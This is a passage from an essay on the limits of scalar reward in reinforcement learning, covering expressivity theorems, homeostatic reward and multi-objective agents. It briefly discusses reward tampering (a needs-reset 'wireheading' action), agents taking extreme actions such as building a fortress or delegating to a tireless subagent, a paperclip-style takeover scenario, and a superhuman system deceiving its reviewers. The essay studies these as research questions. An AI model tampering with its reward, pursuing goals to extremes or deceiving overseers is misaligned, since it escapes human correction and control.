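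Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a small bonus for visiting new places. This raised the best network's success rate to 63%, but a widely used older type of network reached only 18%, and the network without memory almost never succeeded. Exploring more helped only agents that could remember what they found. Rewarding each step of progress along the path also worked well, and one network reached 75% that way without an exploration bonus.

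The soup eater has an easier problem than these agents because her stomach and sense of taste already reflect part of what she has eaten. A designer who wanted an artificial agent with similar appetites could give it a gauge for each food. The agent would then have much less to learn, because it wouldn't have to work out from its rewards that earlier meals matter.

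## Goals that a single reward cannot express

Extra memory solves the soup eater's problem because a single utility function already describes her preferences among whole lunches. Other goals break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so no utility function fits them, however much of the past the state records. Bodily needs may be goals of this kind, depending on how they combine when the outcome is uncertain.

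### Two needs and a coin toss

Suppose a person can choose among three weeks, each scored from 0 to 10 for company and for rest. Week A scores 10 for company and 0 for rest, week B scores 0 and 10, and week C scores 4 for each. She prefers C, because A would leave her exhausted and B would leave her lonely.

No weighted sum of the scores selects C, as long as neither weight is negative. If company has weight w and rest has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while C always scores 4. Ranking the weeks by the lower of their two scores does select C, because its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0.

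Suppose she can also toss a coin to choose between A and B. On average, the toss brings 5 for company and 5 for rest. There are two ways to apply the lower-score idea to the toss. An average-first rule averages the scores for each need and takes the lower average. A minimum-first rule takes the lower score in each possible week and then averages those scores.

| Option | Average company, average rest | Average-first rule | Minimum-first rule |
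|---|---|---|---|
| Week A | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Week B | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Week C | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The average-first rule favours the toss, but the minimum-first rule favours C because the toss always leads to a week with either no company or no rest.

The minimum-first rule gives each week one number and, when the outcome is uncertain, averages those numbers weighted by probability. It is therefore an ordinary utility function and meets all four axioms. To turn it into a reward at each step, the state only has to record her totals for company and rest so far. The reward is any rise in the lower total. If she has had 4 units of company and no rest by Wednesday, her reward so far is 0. When she then gets 4 units of rest, the lower total rises from 0 to 4, so she gets a reward of 4.

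The average-first rule breaks independence. It treats A and B as equally good, so by independence a coin toss between A and B should be as good as a coin toss between B and B, which is just B. But the rule gives the toss between A and B a score of 5 and gives B a score of 0. More memory would not help, because the problem is how the rule treats chance.

She seems to have little reason to prefer the toss for a single week that she can't make up for later. The average-first rule may seem attractive because people imagine repeating the toss. If each option lasted a day and she could catch up on rest, a day of A followed by a day of B would give her a total of 10 for each need, compared with 8 for each from two days of C. She would also alternate under the minimum-first rule if she applied it to both days together.

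Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several separate rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards does. Except in special cases, this rules out the average-first rule, strict priorities, limits on expected returns, and counting how many targets a policy meets. For example, if every policy brought less rest than company, the lower average would always be rest, so a reward for rest alone would produce the same ranking as the average-first rule.

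Skalse and Abate compare their theorem about rewards with an older one by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. Harsanyi showed that if each member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not cover the minimum-first rule, which depends on how company and rest occur together within each week as well as on the average of each.

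### Limits on average amounts

Many practical goals set a limit, such as getting as much food as possible without too much danger. Researchers call a goal constrained when the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping that of another above a set level. Bowling and colleagues show how a single reward can fail to express such a goal, using an agent that chooses left or right twice. Their example has two unnamed rewards, which could stand for food and safety.

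| Choices | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to get the most food on average while keeping average safety at 0 or above. Going left twice yields 1 food but −1 safety, which breaks the limit. Tossing a coin to choose between right-left and right-right is better because it averages 0.5 food and 0 safety, which meets the limit.

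Mixing each of these half and half with right-right reverses the preference. The mixture containing the coin toss averages 0.25 of food and 0.5 of safety, while the mixture containing left-left averages 0.5 of food and 0 of safety. Both meet the limit, so the second is preferred because it has more food, which violates independence.

Continuity fails as well. A coin toss between right-left and right-right (0.5 of food) is better than one between left-right and right-right (no food), and both are better than left-left, which breaks the limit. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst of these to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the best option has no safety to spare, so even a tiny chance of left-left breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than the middle option. With no chance of left-left, the gamble is better than the middle option. It is never equally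 good. (Bowling and colleagues name right-right as the worst option here, which must be a slip, because right-right meets the limit.)

An agent with this goal also does best by acting at random. The only sequence that meets the limit by itself is right-right, which brings no food. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between right-right and left-left, it gets 0.5 of food on average and still meets the limit. With an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

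Goals that penalise unpredictability have a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the goal penalises variance in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom and say that extra state overcomes it.

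An agent that remembers the first number can carry out this policy, but the goal also breaks independence. Suppose the score is the average minus four times the variance. A guaranteed 1 scores 1, which beats a guaranteed 0. Mixing the guaranteed 1 half and half with a guaranteed 0 gives an even chance of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of −0.5. The same mixture leaves the guaranteed 0 unchanged, so it now has the higher score. Abel and colleagues, in their paper on the three dogmas, also name independence as the axiom that rules out risk-sensitive goals.

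### Several rewards with several limits

A designer can describe more kinds of behaviour with several rewards, each with a minimum expected return, than with a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers a designer who has sorted policies into good and bad and wants rewards that separate them. A policy passes if its expected return on every reward reaches the minimum for that reward.

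For example, Alice could not use a single Markov reward to give Bob the task of pressing red in one room and blue in the other. Miura's solution is to give rewards of 0 and 0 for red, and 1 and −1 for blue. With a discount factor of 0.9 and limits of 2 and −8, the returns are as follows.

| Bob's policy | First return (at least 2) | Second return (at least −8) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red in both rooms | 0 | 0 | No |
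| Blue in the first room only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Blue in the second room only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Blue in both rooms | 10 | −10 | No |

No single reward with a single limit can put both good policies above the limit and both bad ones below it, because the two pairs have the same average return under any reward.

Miura proves that suitable rewards and limits always exist for policies that pick a definite action in each state, as long as no good policy behaves exactly like a bad one in the states Bob reaches. The number of rewards never has to exceed the number of bad policies. So vector rewards with limits can separate more sets of policies than a single reward with one limit.

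In this example, though, the second reward adds no information, because it is the first with its sign reversed. The two limits keep the discounted amount of blue between 2 and 8. Having both a floor and a ceiling solves the problem, and the second reward is only a way to express the ceiling.

The method can also accept a bad policy. If Bob chooses a button by coin toss in each room, his expected returns are 5 and −5, so he passes, even though he often presses the same colour twice in a row. No limits on expected returns could exclude him while accepting both good policies, because his expected returns are always the average of theirs. However, a single reward can exclude him if the state includes the last button he pressed, since he would then earn the reward for switching colour only half the time.

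### Bodily needs as limits

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue that an animal's needs are hard to express as a single reward because they work like limits. They accept that having several needs is not enough to show this, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record how urgent each one is. But extreme levels of salt, water or heat can kill an animal, so they conclude that it has to keep each level acceptable rather than maximise a total. They treat gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk as a constrained goal, which can violate the independence and continuity axioms and may require random behaviour, such as foraging half the time.

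The argument is weakest where it moves from lethal limits to limits on averages. A mammal with an even chance of a body temperature of 17°C or 57°C has an expected temperature of 37°C, but it will die either way. Its survival depends on its actual temperature. A limit on actual levels needs only one number for each life, such as how long the animal survives or how many offspring it leaves, and maximising the average of that number satisfies all four axioms.

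A budget of risk would be a limit on an average, because the chance of death is the average number of deaths. But Hamidi and Deacon give no evidence that animals keep to such a budget instead of weighing risk against food. An animal with a budget of 1% a day would accept a risk of 0.9% for a little extra food but refuse a risk of 1.1% for a great deal, whereas an animal that weighed the two would take more risk as the amount of food increased. Until somebody finds such a sharp cut-off, lethal limits are a good reason to include the body's condition in the state, but give little reason to abandon a single utility.

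### Strict priorities

Someone with a strict priority will not give up any of the more important thing for any amount of the less important one. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which meet completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can always be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers and comparing the averages in order of priority. An ordinary utility function is the case in which the list has only one number.

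Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman) describes a simple situation in which two numbers are enough. One outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. A person then chooses the option with the best chance of avoiding that outcome, and considers ordinary utility only to break ties.

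Suppose lunch at home is worth 5, lunch at a restaurant is worth 9, and driving to the restaurant carries a 1 in 10 million risk of a fatal crash. A person who gives safety strict priority eats at home, even if the restaurant is worth 9,000. A single utility can't reproduce this priority. If the crash counts as −1 million, the risk lowers the expected value of driving by only 0.1, so she drives. If it counts as −1 billion, the risk lowers the expected value by 100 and she stays at home, but she would drive if the risk were 1 in 10 billion. A bigger penalty lowers the risk she will accept, but she will always accept some risk.

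The theory extends to rewards at each step. Safe events earn ordinary rewards, but each reward is multiplied by the chance that everything after it stays safe. A lunch worth 9 before a journey with a 10% risk of disaster contributes 8.1. In the paper's example, an agent on a small map turns away from a large reward when the route to it is more dangerous than the other route, but heads for it from a square where both routes are equally dangerous.

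Strict priorities cause less trouble than limits on averages. If an agent has strict priorities and later rewards count for less, some policy without randomness is always best, wherever the agent starts. If its goal instead limits an average, the best policy may need randomness or depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this to such constrained goals breaking independence as well as continuity.

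The practical objection is that ordinary utility would only break ties in safety, which are rare because almost every action slightly changes the risk of death. A person with a strict priority for safety would give up nearly every pleasure for tiny reductions in risk. People who drive across town for a better lunch do not have such a priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice, and that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known environment. For example, if the safest route is always safer than the next by at least 1 in 1,000, a large enough penalty for disaster will lead to the same choices as a strict priority.

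### Preferences with gaps

When a person can't compare two options, such as careers in law and health economics, her preferences violate completeness. Bowling and colleagues point out that economists have had a version of utility theory that doesn't require completeness since Robert Aumann's work in 1962.

Several numbers can describe such gaps if one option counts as better only when it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. Suppose the law career scores 5 for income and 3 for interest, and the health economics career scores 3 and 5. Neither is better than the other. Extra pay raises the law career's income score to 5.1, which makes it better than the original law career but still neither better nor worse than the health economics career, as in the small-improvement argument.

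A person whose preferences do not rank two careers still has to choose between them. She could pick either without violating her preferences, and so could an agent with the same two scores, one for income and one for interest. Anyone who builds the agent must add a rule for such cases, such as a default option or a request for instructions. A weighted sum would also settle the choice, but only by adding a judgement she never made about the relative importance of income and interest.

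Hamidi and Deacon believe that evolution violates completeness. They argue that species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking, and that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and reproduce, which is a threshold to reach rather than a quantity to maximise. But we can infer little about a grasshopper's own preferences from the lack of a ranking between species, because it never has to choose whether to be grass or a grasshopper. A threshold doesn't create gaps in the ranking either, because if persisting counts as 1 and failing to persist as 0, every outcome can be ranked, although many tie.

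### Valuing what one could do

Some goals concern options that a person may never use. An employee may want to be able to leave her job even if she stays in it for life. Skalse and Abate call goals about what is possible "modal" and give the example of always being able to return to the starting point. Like Alice's wish about what Bob would do in a room he never enters, such a goal depends on more than the agent's history, though it need not break any axiom.

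For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly. In the example, she would list every state from which the agent can get back and penalise the rest. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment, so the list would have to change if somebody closed a road. They consider this a serious limitation, since the point of reinforcement learning is to act well in environments the designer doesn't know in advance.

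The limitation matters less for felt satisfaction. If a person feels trapped because she believes she can't leave, that belief is part of her present state, so a reward can depend on it. The reward would then depend on her belief about whether she can leave, which may be wrong.

### Whether a rational agent would have these goals

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that an agent should not have goals that break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that constrained goals "do not always respect our notion" of goals and purposes. They accept that vector rewards express more than scalar ones do, but add that the extra power requires violating at least one axiom.

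The reply is strongest for independence. Suppose the person choosing between weeks uses the average-first rule and has week C, with 4 for company and 4 for rest. Somebody offers to exchange it for a coin toss between a week with 9 for company and 0 for rest and a week with 0 for company and 9 for rest. Both averages are 4.5, so she accepts. The coin gives her 9 for company and 0 for rest. Now that nothing is uncertain, her lower score is 0, so she gladly swaps this week for one with 3 and 3. She wanted both trades when she made them, but they leave her with less company and less rest than she had at the start.

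She could avoid the loss by sticking to her original plan and refusing the second trade. But she would then have to accept a week without rest because it might have been a week without company, and that is a weak reason if she needs rest. The average-first rule makes more sense when the two scores belong to different people, because a coin toss gives each of them a fair chance, but the case for independence is good when both scores belong to one person.

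The reply is weaker for the other two axioms. A strict priority for safety may be excessive, but it leads to consistent plans and does not expose anyone to the trades just described. A person who can't rank two careers has not clearly made a mistake, and forcing her to rank them would not make her wiser. Saying that anything that breaks an axiom is not really a goal would also be circular, because it would make the reward hypothesis true by definition.

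### The dispute over *Reward is enough*

Researchers in artificial intelligence have argued over whether scalar reward, a single number, is enough for intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as learning and perception, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that this reward is one number. They agree that a single number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language or social life. The reward hypothesis is a separate claim about which goals a reward can express, since an agent could become very intelligent by maximising one number even if some goals need several.

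The first disagreement is over what a scalar can express. Silver and colleagues say that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and also different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises, and week C is one of these. They are right about weighted sums, but a scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The minimum-first rule gives each week a single number and selects C. Vamplew and colleagues also use the example of strict priorities, which supports their case better. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk holds only if the agent has enough memory, because an agent whose satisfaction is a curved function of its total reward needs that total in its state.

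Both sides also say that their own approach is the general one. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and say these solutions seldom generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case of a vector with one entry. A vector is the more general signal, but an agent can't choose between rewards of (10, 0) and (4, 4) until someone adds a rule for comparing them. If that rule meets the four axioms, it amounts to a single utility again.

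Keeping the rewards separate can also create difficulties. Vamplew and colleagues point out that standard games between agents with one reward each always have an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, whereas games with several objectives may have none. They offer this as evidence that single-reward and multi-objective problems are fundamentally different, but it is also a reason to prefer a single reward when one is enough.

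Vamplew and colleagues also argue against scalar reward from biology. They accept that evolution selects only for reproductive success, but argue that it has produced animals with many objectives. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of how concentrated the blood is. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one signal could not combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days.

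The evidence for several signals is good, but it does not rule out a single reward. A single reward can give pain a large weight immediately and hunger a weight that grows with the time since the last meal, if the state includes both. Vamplew and colleagues also object that any common currency in the brain would have exchange rates that change with the animal's needs. Hamidi and Deacon, themselves critics of scalar reward, concede that the state can account for such changes.

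Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about adaptability. If the importance of company and rest changes, an agent that has received only their total has to learn again. An agent that receives a separate number for each can follow its present goal while learning what would be best under other weights, as the Reward Bases learner did with food and water. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a single reward might develop its own separate internal signals, as animals did through evolution, but they think building them in is more practical. They cite work in which splitting one reward into several related ones helped an agent learn. However, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* notes that methods for several objectives remain harder to design and analyse.

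An agent given separate rewards can learn some goals that a single reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent could estimate its expected return on each reward and adjust its policy to improve any smooth function of those returns, such as a softened version of the average-first rule. Each adjustment in effect follows a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as the agent learns. If rest has fallen behind company, for example, rest counts for more in the next adjustment.

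The last disagreement is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. They recommend separate rewards for goals such as safety, so that people can inspect the trade-offs and change them after something goes wrong. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could recognise that the right trade-off is unclear, then ask a person or shut down.

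Separate rewards would make such a system easier to inspect and correct, but would not by themselves make it safe. An agent that maximised pebbles and paperclips as two separate rewards would be no safer than one that maximised either alone, because the danger comes from what the designer left out. A designer who remembered to include the parrot could also do so in a single reward, although the weight given to the parrot would then be harder to find and change. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive its reviewers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, whatever form its rewards take.

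## Agents whose reward depends on several needs

A designer who wants an artificial agent to look after several needs can combine them into one reward or keep them apart. Researchers have built agents of both kinds. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the needs. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. In their theory, each need has a set point, which is its ideal level, and the drive is a number measuring how far all the needs are from their set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

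reward = drive before − drive after

The simplest version of the drive squares each deficit and adds the results. If an agent is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water, its drive is 4² + 3² = 25. Suppose the agent now eats five units of food, one at a time.

| Unit of food | Food level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 short | 9 + 9 = 18 | 7 |
| Second | 2 short | 4 + 9 = 13 | 5 |
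| Third | 1 short | 1 + 9 = 10 | 3 |
| Fourth | At the set point | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 too much | 1 + 9 = 10 | −1 |

Although the agent receives a single number at each step, food becomes less rewarding as it eats and eventually becomes a punishment. An agent that always takes the larger reward also keeps its two needs in balance. A first unit of water would give a reward of 5, less than the first unit of food, so the agent starts with food. After one unit, both deficits are 3, and the agent then alternates between food and water.

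This is the general method for turning a utility function into rewards, with utility equal to minus the drive. Keramati and Gutkin add the claim that the past matters only through the present levels of the needs. That claim is incomplete for the soup eater, because people lose their appetite for the food they have just eaten more than for other foods that would supply the same energy. A designer could add a separate need for each flavour, but it would be odd to call these bodily needs.

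### When one need affects another

Keramati and Gutkin's own formula for the drive is more flexible. It raises each deficit to a power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root of the total. When n is larger than m and m is larger than 1, the reward has four properties that they also find in animals:

- A larger portion is more rewarding, as long as it does not overshoot the set point.
- The same portion is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.
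- A certain portion is better than a gamble with the same average.
- An unmet need makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one.

The sum of squares has the first three properties but not the fourth, because the first unit of food gives a reward of 7 no matter how thirsty the agent is. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward is still 7 if the agent has enough water, but it falls to about 5.6 if the agent is 3 units short of water and 2.3 if it is 6 units short. As evidence for this effect, Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. The effect is a milder form of the rule that only the lowest score counts, because severe thirst reduces the value of food but never to zero.

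### Why discounting matters

Drive reduction would be a poor design if an agent could earn more by letting its needs get worse and then relieving them. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it can't, provided that later rewards count for less. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the later drives low. Suppose a meal removes the whole food deficit in one step and a drink removes the whole water deficit. If the agent eats first, the drive falls from 25 to 9 to 0, for rewards of 16 and 9. If it drinks first, the drive falls from 25 to 16 to 0, for rewards of 9 and 16. When γ is 0.9, the return is 24.1 for eating first and 23.4 for drinking first, so the agent deals with the larger need first.

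Without discounting, both orders give a total reward of 25, as does any other route from the same start to the set points. An agent could let its drive rise to 400 before recovering, and its rewards of −375 and +400 would still add up to 25. A real animal might die on the way. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But the problem arises because the agent is rewarded for changes in its drive. If it instead received a penalty at every step equal to its current drive, it would have reason to avoid such detours even without discounting.

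An agent that looks ahead may also have to move away from a set point to avoid a larger deviation later. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up early reduced the total deviation over the day.

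### Rewards that arrive before the need changes

Food takes time to digest, but it is rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on that estimate. The need changes only by the amount the body absorbs.

They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of another. Only the group that received water in the mouth switched to the yellow key. In a related test, animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water, whatever share of it had gone directly to the stomach. As the theory predicts, water in the stomach ended the animals' thirst but did not teach them to seek more.

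An estimate can be wrong, however. Keramati and Gutkin explain that saccharin, a sweetener without calories, is appealing because its food value is overestimated. In the example above, suppose a sip of sweetener tastes like one unit of food. The first sip gives a reward of 7 but leaves the agent 4 units short, so each further sip also gives 7 until the agent learns that the taste is misleading.

They explain overeating by adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food. If each unit in the table brought a bonus of 2, the reward would be 1 instead of −1 for the fifth unit and −1 instead of −3 for the sixth, so the agent would stop one unit above its set point. With a bonus of 200, it would stop 100 units above the set point. The squared drive still stops the agent eventually, but a designer who adds an ordinary reward to a homeostatic one can no longer assume that the agent will stop near the right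 amount.

A larger gap is that the theory covers only rewards that serve a regulated need. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge. Nobody has measured a set point for company as physiologists have for body temperature, so the theory is better supported for hunger than for satisfaction in general. The theory also assumes fixed set points. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points that shift with experience might explain drug tolerance. The same change might help explain hedonic adaptation, though they do not attempt this.

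### A separate learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared an agent that combines its needs with one that keeps them separate. Both moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent could observe its own four internal levels and the resource levels on nearby squares only. The internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Moving onto a square raised each internal level by the amount of that resource there. An agent that stayed where one resource was concentrated would therefore meet one need while its other levels fell.

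The first agent was a single neural network that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward for all four needs together. The second had four smaller networks, one for each need, with about as many adjustable parameters in total. Each network learned from the drop in its own drive. The agent added up the four networks' values for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Suppose the food network gives a step north a value of 4 and a step east a value of 1, while the water network gives them 0 and 2. North then scores 4 and east 3, so the agent goes north. As the agent fills up on food, the food network's values shrink and the water network's values begin to determine the direction.

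The Reward Bases model also keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward, but it multiplies each estimate by the current need. In the design described here, each network receives the internal levels as input and must learn how much they matter. Both designs use several learning signals but still compare all options on one scale when choosing.

The four separate networks did better than the single network in three ways. Reinforcement learning agents usually need to act at random for a while to find out what is available, and the single network improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this period. The four networks matched or beat the best single network with almost no random period. They also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above its set point. The single network lost control of the other three levels and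 did not clearly recover, while the four networks kept them steady.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute the first result to conflict between the needs. When hunger takes the agent to the food, the water network gets data from a part of the grid where it would not have sent the agent. This explanation is plausible, and the effect would be an advantage, because designers otherwise have to decide how much random behaviour to give an agent.

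The result with the fixed level is harder to interpret because the two agents had different rewards. They used the formula with n = 4 and m = 2, in which one unmet need lowers the reward for meeting another. For the single network, the fourth level, stuck at 20, counts as a very large unmet need because it is 15 units above its set point. If one other level is 1 unit short and the rest are at their set points, correcting it would normally earn a reward of 1, but with the fourth level stuck it earns about 0.002. The separate networks' rewards for the other three needs don't change. The single network may therefore have failed because its reward had almost vanished, rather than because one network was learning about four needs. Giving the single network the plain sum of squares would test this, since the four separate rewards also add up to that.

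A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a variety of environments. The separate learners again explored without outside help and coped better with change, and they kept their needs near the set points as the number of needs increased. The researchers attribute the last two advantages partly to efficient representation, since each subagent can concentrate on what matters for its own need. They suggest this may be why people have long been described as having "multiple selves".

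Adding up the networks' values also has a drawback. In this kind of learning, each network estimates a move's value as if it alone would choose every later move, but the other three also influence those choices. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the subagents as competing when the agent selects an action. Only adding up their values may resolve that competition badly. Dulberg and colleagues propose another learner that would adjust the weight given to each need.

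### The safety case for needs that can be satisfied

An agent that earns +1 for every pebble always gains by collecting another. If its reward were homeostatic, with a target of 100 pebbles, it would gain nothing from the 101st. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) credits Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö with proposing such bounded objectives as safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

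Having several needs should add to this effect. With squared deficits, reducing a shortfall from 10 units to 9 yields a reward of 19, but reducing it from 1 to 0 yields only 1. As one need approaches its target, working on the others becomes relatively more rewarding, so the agent has little reason to neglect everything else for one need. Once it has met all its needs, it can rest until one of them falls short again. It also has less to lose from being switched off than an agent that could have kept collecting pebbles.

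However, an agent that can gain only a limited amount may still go to extremes to gain it. Suppose the agent has its 100 pebbles but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one is missing. Its expected drive is then 0.001. If building a fortress around the pebbles would remove the doubt without sacrificing anything else the agent cares about, it will build one. Under the same conditions, it will hand the job to a second agent that has no other needs and never rests.

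Other needs can keep the agent from building the fortress. If building it would leave the agent one unit short of energy, its reward would fall by 1, which outweighs the gain of 0.001. The safety case therefore depends on whether the agent's needs include the things that extreme actions would damage. For example, a need for energy would not stop it from building the fortress on somebody's house.

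Pihlakas and Pyykkö built eight small grid environments to test for problems such as pursuing a bounded goal without limit or neglecting one objective for another. In a separate 2025 study, Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose gave language models simple tasks that ran for many steps, such as keeping one or more levels near a target or harvesting a resource without exhausting it. The models understood the goals and often did well for a long time. Many then began increasing a quantity they were supposed to hold steady, or pursuing one objective and ignoring the rest, and they usually did not recover.

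That is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, though newer models may do better. The models were already trained when they received these tasks, so this was not a test of homeostatic reward. To find out whether a bounded reward leads to moderate behaviour, researchers have to train an agent on one.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer did this in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 area around it. It gets no reward from the task until it finishes, and then gets a reward of up to 1, reduced slightly for each step it took.

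To help the agent, Metoyer added a homeostatic reward with three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly, and the ideal level is 0. The starting drive is 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. In some runs the agent had an extra action that reset all three needs to 0 without advancing the task. Using this action is a form of wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward channel.

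It might seem that an agent could collect endless reward by letting its needs grow and resetting them again and again. A short proof shows that it can't. The rewards over an episode of T steps are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

When the rewards are added up, every drive between the first and the last cancels. The drive can't be negative, so the total reward can't exceed the starting drive, D₀, which is 0.75. Resetting the needs doesn't raise this limit, because it only makes the next drive 0, which the proof already allows. For example, an agent that resets its needs at the start earns 0.75. If each need then grows to 0.1, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03. A second reset only earns back that 0.03. Discounting doesn't raise the limit either.

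The proof requires the reward to track the real change in the needs. The agent that drinks sweetener earns 7 with each sip while its food deficit stays the same, so after four sips its total reward is 28, more than its starting drive of 25.

In Metoyer's grid worlds, an episode in which the agent fails the task therefore has a return of at most 0.75. He calculated the return for success, including the homeostatic reward, from the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts of each task. At the settings where agents had the reset action, the best solutions he checked had a return of at least 1.46 on every layout. These solutions used the reset once or twice and then finished the task, as would an agent that maximised its reward.

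### Most agents with the reset action never learned the task

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. He varied how fast the needs grew (by 1/160 or 1/40 per step) and whether PPO normalised its learning signal by rescaling it within each small batch of experience. He trained 20 agents at each setting, for two million steps each, and counted an agent as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

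| Task and setting | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal behind a door, slow growth, normalised | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door, slow growth, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door, fast growth, normalised | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door, fast growth, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ball behind a door, slow growth, normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

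In the first task, only 2 of 80 agents with the reset action succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The difference is far too large to be chance. The agents' limited view can't explain it either, since agents with the same view solved the task without the reset action.

The failed agents behaved almost at random rather than pressing the reset constantly. Choosing evenly among the seven actions would mean using the reset on 14% of steps. At slow growth, the agents used it on about 6% of steps with normalisation and 10% without. At fast growth, they used it on 27% and 19%, respectively. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. When Metoyer ran the trained agents again on the 200 layouts, they received 93–96% of the maximum homeostatic reward, but less than half the total reward of the best solutions.

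The homeostatic reward helped agents unless they could reset it. With slow growth and normalisation, 11 of 20 agents solved the first task without the homeostatic reward. Adding the reward raised this to all 20, but also adding the reset action lowered it to 1.

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that a small, frequent learning signal from the homeostatic reward may drown out the rare reward for finishing the task. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns most of the 0.75, so the homeostatic reward can mostly teach it only when to press. Nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success declined.

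### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged the agent each time it used the reset, at the slow growth rate and with normalisation.

| Cost of each reset | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
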